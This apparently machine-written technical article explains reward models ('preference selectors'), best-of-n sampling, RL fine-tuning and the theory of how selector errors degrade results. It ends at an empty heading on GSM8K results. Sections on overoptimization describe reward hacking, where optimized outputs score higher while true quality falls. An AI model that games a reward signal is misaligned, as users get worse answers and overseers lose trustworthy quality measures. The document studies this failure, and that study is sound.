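# Best-of-n sampling and fine-tuning with a trained preference selector

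## What a preference selector is and the two ways to use it

A preference selector is a model that scores text by how much people would like it. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train the selector to predict their choices. A language model can produce many answers to one question, some much better than others, and the scores give a rough idea of which are better. Developers can use a selector in two ways. They can generate several answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, or they can use the scores to train the language model to write better answers on its first try.

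A selector is needed because pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and the likely text it learns to write is often not what the person asking wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained on instructions and preferences, replies with two sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

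Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good human-written answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explained the limits of imitation. Imitation raises the probability of whatever the human wrote, without distinguishing serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also teaches the model to copy the bad human examples along with the good. Good examples are also expensive. People can usually tell which of two answers is better faster than they can write an ideal one, and for some tasks they can recognise good work but not produce it.

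### From comparisons to a score

Each training example starts with a prompt and two or more completions, which are the texts a model writes in reply. In a typical pair from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One completion names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and that choice completes the training example. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

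In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four completions at once and asked for the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. In early experiments they had asked people to score each completion on its own, but people struggled to do so consistently. Comparisons are also noisy. In the Reddit project, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and the labelers they hired agreed with them 77% of the time, so no selector could predict every individual choice.

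The selector usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with a linear layer that outputs a single number. The model takes the prompt and completion together as input, and its output at the last token is the score, r.

To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

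P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point lead gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

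Training then adjusts the selector's weights to maximize the probability of the observed choices. For each comparison, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the selector scores the chosen completion one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Developers usually go through the data only once because a second pass tends to overfit.

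The formula's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. This is why Stiennon and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Annotators also compare only completions to the same prompt, so the data give no basis for ranking a 0.8 on one prompt above a 0.7 on another. Finally, annotators differ in how they judge quality, but the formula assumes that they all share one scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

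Most papers call the selector a reward model or a preference model. The base model is the language model before anyone applies a selector to it. It may have had instruction tuning as well as pretraining. Papers often call it the reference policy.

### Choosing among samples: best-of-n

Best-of-n is the simplest thing to do with a selector.

1. Draw n completions from the base model for the same prompt, independently and with enough randomness that they differ.
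2. Score each one with the selector.
3. Return the completion with the highest score and discard the rest.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as using the base model. The method never changes the model's weights and needs only samples from it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve an in-car assistant it rents from another company. The manufacturer cannot retrain the assistant, but it can ask for several answers and use its own customers' feedback to choose among them. The drawback is that each answer takes n completions to produce. According to Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

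Best-of-n is also called reranking. Some researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, call it rejection sampling, which can be confusing because that term more often refers to a training method.

### Changing the model: three kinds of fine-tuning

Selector-guided fine-tuning covers any change to the language model's weights that uses the selector's scores as the training signal. The version closest to best-of-n is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers take a set of training prompts, draw several completions for each from the current model, score them all, and then train the model on the best ones with the ordinary supervised loss. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt as a typical number. A small example of his, with five prompts and four completions each, shows that there is a choice to make about what "best" means:

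| Prompt | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 | Completion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the top completion for each prompt gives five training examples, one per row, while taking the top five scores in the whole table gives two examples from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. Lambert points out that the second rule can tilt training towards easy prompts. It also relies on comparisons between prompts, which the annotators never made. As a control, he suggests training a second copy of the model on completions picked at random. If the model trained on the selector's picks does no better than this copy, the selector is contributing nothing on those prompts.

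RL fine-tuning uses the scores more directly. The model writes completions, the selector scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring completions become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats with the updated model. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one step. Writing π for the model in training, x for a prompt and y for a completion, the aim is to maximise

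E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its strength. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of completions has moved. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over completions the new model writes, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the new model always gives the same completion to a prompt, and the base model gave that completion 1% of the time, the divergence on that prompt is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

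In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each completion's score. If training has made a completion ten times as probable as it was under the base model, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the model's output and to keep that output similar to the text the selector was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues, whose annotators judged only the style of a passage, also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

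Liu and colleagues derive an exact solution to the objective, which multiplies the base model's probability for each completion by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this solution. With β at 0.5, if one completion scores one point more than another, the solution increases the ratio of its probability to the other's by a factor of e², about 7.4. The size of the scores therefore matters in RL fine-tuning. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, but it doesn't change which completions best-of-n picks.

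Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that its single sample has the same distribution as the winner of best-of-n. If the base model writes the selector's top-scoring completion 10% of the time, best-of-4 returns it about 34% of the time. A perfectly distilled model would also write it about 34% of the time, but would generate only one completion per prompt. The method overlaps with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, since supervised training on the top completion for each prompt would reach the same distribution with enough data and a flexible enough model. Distillation differs in making that distribution the explicit goal, which leaves room for other training losses.

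*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on human comparisons. It raises the probability of each chosen completion relative to the rejected one, using the base model as the reference point. DPO is an alternative to selector-guided fine-tuning because it needs neither a separate selector nor reinforcement learning.

### How to tell whether it worked

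The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's completion to another's. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, count a tie as half a win, so a model with 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 60%. A win rate means little unless the opponent is known. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a vividly descriptive style, people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller summarization model won only 61% of the time, but it was up against human-written summaries, which a supervised model ten times its size beat 43% of the time.

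A rising selector score is much weaker evidence, because the selector only approximates human judgment. Past some point, a higher score can go with lower true quality, a problem called overoptimization or reward hacking. Schweisthal and colleagues show this with three language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with checkable answers. As n grew, the score of the selected answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Fine-tuning has the same problem. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to optimize an early selector's score more and more strongly, their labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the selector's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

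Coverage is how much probability the base model already gives to good completions. If the model writes a correct proof once in a thousand tries, ten samples will contain no correct proof about 99% of the time, and then even a perfect selector can't help. RL fine-tuning has much the same problem, since it can only reinforce completions that the model actually produces. Sriraman and Block define coverage formally as the probability that a completion drawn from a good comparison model is at least M times more probable under that model than under the base model. A large value means that the base model covers good completions poorly.

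### Where the idea came from

Researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning (RL) in 2017. Their annotators compared one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. The same year, other groups also used human judgments to train dialogue systems. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarization in 2020. They used RL fine-tuning for their main models, and best-of-n to compare their selectors with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, as the selection grew stricter. Human preference for the summaries selected with ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

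## Theory: what selection does when the selector is right

Suppose the selector is always right, so that whenever it scores one completion above another, the first is better. With a few lines of algebra, we can then calculate exactly how likely each completion is to win best-of-n, how far the winner's distribution has moved from the base model's, and how often the winner beats an ordinary sample. The same algebra shows which kind of RL fine-tuning is equivalent to best-of-n.

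### How likely each completion is to win

The selector's scores rank all the completions the base model might write for a given prompt. A completion's quantile, F, is the probability that a new sample from the base model scores no higher than it does. A completion with F = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base model's samples.

Now draw n completions. The best of them has a quantile of u or less only if all n of them do. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it falls at or below u with probability u, and n independent draws all do so with probability u^n. The density of the winner's quantile is the slope of that curve, n·u^(n−1), while the density for a single draw is 1 everywhere. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a completion at quantile F by

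n · F^(n−1).

With n = 4, this factor is 4 at the top of the ranking, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the tenth percentile. It equals 1 at about F = 0.63, so about the top 37% of completions become more likely and the rest become less likely. With n = 16, only the top 17% become more likely, and the median completion becomes about 2,000 times less likely. For any n, no completion becomes more than n times as likely as it was.

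Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this formula under the assumption that scores vary continuously and no two completions tie. Real models can write the same completion twice, especially when the answer is short. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact version for a finite list of completions with distinct scores. If F⁻ is the probability that a fresh sample scores strictly lower, the completion wins with probability

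F^n − (F⁻)^n.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats this completion, and the second removes the cases where all the draws fall below it. When every completion is individually rare, F and F⁻ are almost equal, so the exact formula reduces to the simple one.

### The matching reinforcement-learning problem

Ideal RL fine-tuning multiplies each completion's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, which researchers call exponential tilting. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that best-of-n has the same form. Use log F as the reward in place of the selector's score, and set the penalty β to 1/(n−1). The multiplier becomes

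e^((n−1) · log F) = F^(n−1),

which is the best-of-n factor, with the leading n supplied by the rescaling. Best-of-n is thus the exact solution to an RL problem, and n sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1 and best-of-16 to β = 1/15. For a finite list of completions the reward needs a small correction, which is never larger than log n/(n−1), or about 0.18 when n is 16.

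Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, started from the other end and asked what a model should maximise in order to imitate best-of-n. They found that the objective is always at least

(n−1) · E[log F] − KL(π ‖ π_base),

where they take F to mean the chance of a strictly lower score. This has the same structure as the usual RL objective, with the log quantile in place of the score.

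The reward log F depends only on a completion's rank, so any change to the scores that keeps their order does not affect best-of-n. The reward also rises much faster at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.11. As Sessa and colleagues observe, the reward does more to discourage bad completions than to encourage excellent ones.

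Best-of-n and RL on the raw score can still produce the same distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) showed in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous scores, this happens exactly when log F is linear in the score, which means that the scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. Otherwise the two distributions differ, though sometimes only slightly.

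Best-of-n and the tilted distribution can also converge as completions get longer. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a toy model that picks each token independently, with a score that is the sum of per-token scores. The argument is that if a method stays within the same KL limit as the tilted distribution and nearly matches its mean score, the two distributions must be close. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In both cases n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token completion would need an n of about 22,000, so the theorems explain why the two distributions are similar more than they describe anything a developer would run.

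### Distance from the base model and win rate

The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), and both of the usual summary figures follow from it. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners. That is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Best-of-n's win rate against the base model is n/(n+1), the average quantile of its winning completion. In Beirami and colleagues' explanation, we draw n+1 completions from the base model, give n to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent. Each completion is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent has the best one with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins the rest of the time.

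| n | KL formula, nats | Win rate against the base model | Equivalent penalty on log F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 0.067 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 0.016 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 0.000017 |

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL figure is only an upper bound, though researchers had quoted it as exact for several years. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n returns the good output every time, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. The win rate in this example can't exceed 75%, because the base model also produces the good output half the time and those comparisons are ties.

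The reason is clearer if we represent each completion as a stretch of the ranking from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability. Best-of-n in effect draws n random points on that line and keeps the highest. The formula measures how far the highest point's distribution is from that of a single random point. But the user sees only which stretch the point fell in, and discarding its exact position cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart.

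The size of the formula's error depends on the prompt. If the winning completion has probability ε under the base model, the formula is accurate when n·ε is far below 1 and can be badly wrong when n·ε is far above 1. A prompt for a long essay falls in the first range. For "What is the capital of France?", which Beirami and colleagues tested on Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at an n of about 20. The error is consistently an overestimate, so published graphs that use the formula place best-of-n too far from the base model, and its real trade-off is at least as good as those graphs show.

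### Why logarithmic growth is a limit

Best-of-n sampling can make no completion more than n times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log n. Past small values of n, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Raising the divergence from 3.17 nats to 10 takes about 60,000 samples per answer instead of 64.

The comparison with 10 nats comes from Hilton and Gao's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (OpenAI, 2022). They reported that in tasks such as summarization, RL fine-tuning could typically move about 10 nats from the original model before true quality began to fall. They considered the logarithmic growth of this distance with n the main limitation of best-of-n, and thought the method suitable only for a small amount of optimization. They added that the improvement per nat differs between methods, and that at small distances it is greater for best-of-n than for RL.

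The win-rate column hides this limit because it compares every winner with the same fixed opponent, the base model. At n = 64, the winner already beats an ordinary sample 98.5% of the time, so the win rate can rise by only another 1.5 points, even though a completion that the model would write once in a million tries may be far better than one at the 98th percentile.

The winner's expected score also grows slowly with n. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 4 samples to 16 raises it by about 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 64 raises it by about 0.58. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as an exponential tilt on the raw score, whose strength grows only with the square root of log n.

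Training can get around the limit because it changes the model being sampled. Sessa and colleagues note that applying best-of-n to the output of best-of-n is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original model. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2, each starting from a model that exactly reproduces the previous round's output distribution, would equal best-of-65,536 on the original model.

### A worked example

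Suppose a base model can give only four replies to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the selector scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. Best-of-4 returns the worst reply only when all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. It returns the second-worst with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.347. The same calculation gives 0.405 for the second-best and 0.185 for the best.

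The table compares this with two tilted distributions, with strengths chosen so that all three are equally far from the base model. One tilts on the score, as ideal RL fine-tuning would. The other tilts on the quantile, counting ties as half.

| Distribution | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean score | Win rate | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0 |
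| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 0.776 | 0.566 |
| Tilt on score | 0.138 | 0.232 | 0.326 | 0.305 | 1.80 | 0.767 | 0.566 |
| Tilt on quantile | 0.082 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.213 | 1.75 | 0.778 | 0.566 |

For best-of-4, the general formulas give a KL divergence of 0.636 nats and a win rate of 0.8. Both actual values are lower here because there are so few possible replies that the same one often turns up twice.

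Tilting on the score gives a higher mean score than best-of-4 but a lower win rate. It produces the best reply 30% of the time, against 19% for best-of-4, but it also produces the worst reply more than twice as often. The mean score is still higher because a 3 counts three times as much as a 1. The win rate is lower because the reply with score 2 already beats or ties with 95% of the base model's output, so replacing it with the best reply wins few additional comparisons, while the worst reply loses to half of that output.

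### Which method is best depends on the yardstick

The tilt on the score has, by definition, the highest mean score at a given KL divergence. Gui and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for win rate. A model's win rate against the base model is the average quantile of its completions. Maximising it under a KL limit is therefore ordinary KL-regularized RL with the quantile F as the reward. The solution multiplies each base probability by e^(cF), where the constant c depends on how much divergence the limit allows.

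Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n always comes close to the optimal win rate. With continuous scores, the gap at equal KL is less than one percentage point. It is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum wins about 67.6%. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and about 80.4%. The gap shrinks because best-of-n tilts on log F, while the optimum tilts on F. When n is large, nearly all the winners are near the top of the ranking, where log F is almost exactly F − 1. Subtracting a constant from a reward doesn't change the tilted distribution, so the two distributions nearly coincide.

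Whether this makes best-of-n the better method depends on whether the scores carry information beyond their order. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because comparisons show which completion is better without fixing a scale, and changing the scale can reverse which method has the higher mean score. The Bradley–Terry model does supply a scale, but only someone who trusts the model for more than the ordering has a reason to care about mean score. Win rate, however, counts a narrow win as much as an overwhelming one, and Gui and colleagues accept that it is the wrong measure where scores have an absolute meaning.

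Best-of-n reweights completions by rank alone, ignoring the size of the differences between their scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a small example where this matters a lot. Three completions have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the rarest is five times as valuable as the next best. Judged by mean score, best-of-n stays well short of the best achievable trade-off until n reaches about 50.

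These comparisons also assume ideal RL fine-tuning, which real training only approximates. Yang and colleagues point out that in practice best-of-n often gives a better balance of score and KL than models trained by RL. If both are measured correctly, that can only mean that the RL training fell short of its optimum.

The ranking changes again when methods are also compared by the number of samples they use. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing completions until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of the base model's completions reach that score, the method needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the base model and, with continuous scores, wins 1 − w/2 of comparisons. With w at one quarter, it uses four draws on average, like best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of the time instead of 80%, but its divergence is 1.39 nats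 instead of 0.64. When held to 0.64 nats, it wins only about 74% of the time. Rewind-and-repeat therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of samples, but less often for the same divergence.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both how much computation each answer takes and how far the output moves from the base model. Soft best-of-n, the method that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduced, separates the two. It draws n completions and scores them as before, but then picks one at random, choosing completion i with probability

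e^(r_i/λ) / (e^(r_1/λ) + … + e^(r_n/λ)).

The temperature λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ falls towards zero, and approaches sampling from the base model as λ grows, because the choice among candidates becomes uniform. With two candidates and λ = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

As n increases with λ held fixed, the output approaches the distribution that tilts on the raw score. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, give a short proof for bounded scores and note that the limit is exactly the optimum of RL fine-tuning with β equal to λ. Intuitively, the candidates already appear in proportion to their base probabilities, and the random choice weights each one by e^(r/λ). As the pool grows, the denominator that normalizes these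 weights approaches a constant, which leaves the tilting formula.

The original paper also shows how quickly this happens. The KL divergence from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of e^(r/λ) under the base model, divided by the square of its mean. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. In the four-reply example, with λ at about 0.97 to match the tilt on score, the bound is 0.37 nats for 4 samples and 0.03 for 64.

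Convergence is much slower at low temperatures. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper gives a simpler bound of sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 64 samples, this is 0.02 nats at λ = 0.5, but 86 nats at λ = 0.1, which guarantees nothing. A strong tilt puts most of its weight on completions that the base model rarely writes, and a pool of 64 may contain none of them. Soft best-of-n can therefore reproduce mild RL fine-tuning with little compute, but like ordinary best-of-n, it runs short of samples when the target is far from the base model.

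Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, for any n, soft best-of-n is no further from the base model in KL divergence than the tilted distribution it approaches. If a developer chooses λ to keep the tilted distribution within a KL limit, soft best-of-n will also stay within that limit, even with a small pool of samples.

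Phan and colleagues also use only the scores to estimate the divergence. The estimate for each pool is log n minus the entropy of its selection probabilities. It is zero if all the candidates are equally likely to be picked and log n if one is certain to be picked. The average over many pools is an upper bound on the true divergence and exceeds the divergence of the tilted limit by less than log 2. Earlier guarantees depended only on the range of the scores, so they were the same whether high-scoring completions were common or rare.

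### Estimating every n from one pool

A researcher could measure how quality changes with n by running best-of-n many times at each value, but each run uses n new samples. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a method that needs far fewer samples. The researcher draws one pool of N completions, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest. Any n of them form a fair trial of best-of-n, so averaging the quality of the selected completion over every possible group of n gives an unbiased estimate.

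There is no need to go through the groups one by one. Sort the pool from the lowest selector score to the highest. The completion at rank i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 completions below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, this happens in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) groups. If q_i is the quality of the completion at rank i, the estimate is

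the sum, from i = n to N, of q_i · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

For example, a pool of five completions might have true qualities of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, listed from lowest to highest selector score. For n = 1, the estimate is the plain average, 5.2. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate is 6.7. For n = 3, they are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the estimate is 7.4. The same five judged completions are enough to estimate the whole curve from best-of-1 to best-of-5.

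The estimates become less reliable as n approaches N. At n = N there is only one group, so the estimate for each question depends on a single completion, and *WebGPT* averages over many questions to reduce the noise. The judge that supplies q also has to be separate from the selector that ranks the completions. *WebGPT* used a second selector as the judge, trained on a different part of the comparison data.

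### What it means to take the ranking as true

Every win rate derived above uses the same selector to choose a completion and to compare it with a random sample. At n = 64, the selector prefers its own choice 98.5% of the time. This rate holds for any selector, including one that scores completions by their length. It applies to human preferences only if people would rank the completions in the same order.

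The results about tilting on the score require the selector to get the gaps between scores right, as well as the order. If a selector ranked every completion correctly but exaggerated the gaps at the top, best-of-n would give the same results, but RL fine-tuning and soft best-of-n would favour the highest-scoring completions too strongly.

If the ranking is correct, drawing more samples also never lowers the expected quality of the selected answer. Under this theory, the only reasons to limit n are the compute needed for sampling and the wish to stay close to the base model. Selector errors add another reason, because a larger pool gives the selector more chances to pick a completion it has overrated.

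## Theory: what happens when the selector makes mistakes

Suppose the base model's ordinary completions have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the selector ranks all of them correctly. One completion in 1,000 has a quality of 0, but the selector scores it above every ordinary completion. The selector still picks the better of two random completions 99.8% of the time.

Best-of-n returns the worthless completion whenever the pool contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. Otherwise, the winner's average quality is n/(n+1).

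| n | Chance that the worthless completion wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.92 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 0.36 |

Up to about 31 samples, the benefit of a larger pool outweighs the risk of choosing a worthless sample. After that, more samples barely improve a good winner but keep raising the chance of a worthless one. The winner's score rises throughout, so the scores do not show this change.

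The damage from selector errors depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. If quality and the selector's errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, the winner's true quality would keep rising with n, but more slowly than with a perfect selector. Rare completions that the selector badly overrates are dangerous because best-of-n can make each of them up to n times as likely. An error that hardly matters in a single sample can therefore affect most answers when n is large.

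### The best that any method can do

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much these errors must cost. They assume that each completion has a true reward, which the developer can't see, and a selector score that approximates it. They measure the selector's quality by its squared error on the base model's own completions:

ε² = E[(score − true reward)²].

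They then compare a method's average true reward with that of some better model, the comparator. The difference is the method's shortfall, which they call regret. It depends on how well the base model covers the comparator's completions, which they measure with the coverage coefficient

C = E[π*(y) / π_base(y)],

where π* is the comparator and the average is over completions that it writes. If the comparator always gives a completion that the base model writes 1% of the time, C is 100. A larger C means worse coverage.

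Their lower bound applies to any method that samples from the base model and sees only the scores and the base model's probabilities. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which the shortfall is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, the selector's typical error ε is 0.05, and C is 100. The bound is then 0.125. To see why, suppose the comparator produces only completions from a group that makes up 1% of the base model's output. The selector could be exactly right about the other 99% and wrong by 0.5 about this group, and its typical error would still be only 0.05, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 = 0.05². We can't tell from the scores whether the group is excellent or mediocre. More sampling doesn't help, because every new completion from the group gets the same misleading score.

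### How best-of-n falls short of that limit

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

again with scores from 0 to 1 and with n large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's output. The second term is the cost of the selector's errors, and it grows with n.

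The best n, which balances the two terms, is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then roughly (C · ε²)^(1/3), leaving out logarithms. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the selector's typical error 1,000 times smaller would reduce the lower bound 1,000-fold, but the guaranteed limit on best-of-n's shortfall only 100-fold.

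Huang and colleagues showed that a better proof could not close this gap, since there are cases in which best-of-n's shortfall grows with the square root of n. They also showed that for every n there is a case with a shortfall of about ε^(2/3) or more. The cause is again that best-of-n has only one setting, n, so a developer can't search harder for good completions without also letting the output move further from the base model.

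Best-of-n reaches the optimal rate if the comparator makes no completion far more likely than the base model does. This condition limits the maximum of the ratio π*/π_base, whereas C is the ratio's average. The maximum and the average are equal for questions with right and wrong answers. If the base model is correct 10% of the time, a comparator that keeps only the base model's correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so both are 10. For open-ended text, the maximum can be very large even when the average is modest.

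### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, has a second setting, β, that limits how far the output can move from the base model. The number of samples then affects only how accurately the method carries out the selection.

1. Draw n completions from the base model and score them.
2. Give each completion the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its score. Choose the cutoff λ so that the average weight in the pool is exactly 1.
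3. Calculate the largest weight that any completion could have, which is (R − λ)/β, where R is the top of the scoring scale.
4. Draw n new completions and go through them in order. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one that passes.
5. If none passes, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose five completions have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, β is 0.2, and the maximum possible score is 1. The cutoff is then 0.375, and the weights are 0, 0.125, 0.625, 1.625 and 2.625. A new completion passes with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, 3.125, so one with a score of 0.9 passes 84% of the time, one with 0.7 passes 52% of the time, and one with 0.2 never passes.

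The method multiplies a completion's base probability by the weight, which grows linearly with the score. With β at 0.2, the weight therefore can't exceed 6, however many samples the developer draws, so the worthless completion in the opening example could win at most 0.6% of the time. Best-of-n has no such limit as n grows. Ideal RL fine-tuning has a looser limit, since exponential tilting with the same β can multiply a completion's probability by as much as e⁵, or about 148. Huang and colleagues note that the tilted distribution can miss the optimal rate whatever the value of β, as best-of-n can.

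These weights exactly solve an RL objective that penalises χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The χ² divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities rather than its logarithm, so it penalises large increases much more heavily. Up to constants, it equals the coverage coefficient. InferenceTimePessimism is "pessimistic" because it treats high scores on rare completions as less trustworthy.

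With β set to ε/√C, the method's worst-case shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example where ε is 0.05 and C is 100, β would be 0.005, and the method would need at least a few hundred samples. Huang and colleagues proved that any method needs about 1/ε samples to reach the lower bound, while best-of-n needs about ε^(−2/3) to reach its own, weaker optimum. Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee holds for every larger n. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still decline as n grows, but it can't fall below that level. The developer has to choose β without knowing C or ε.

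### The results on GSM8K

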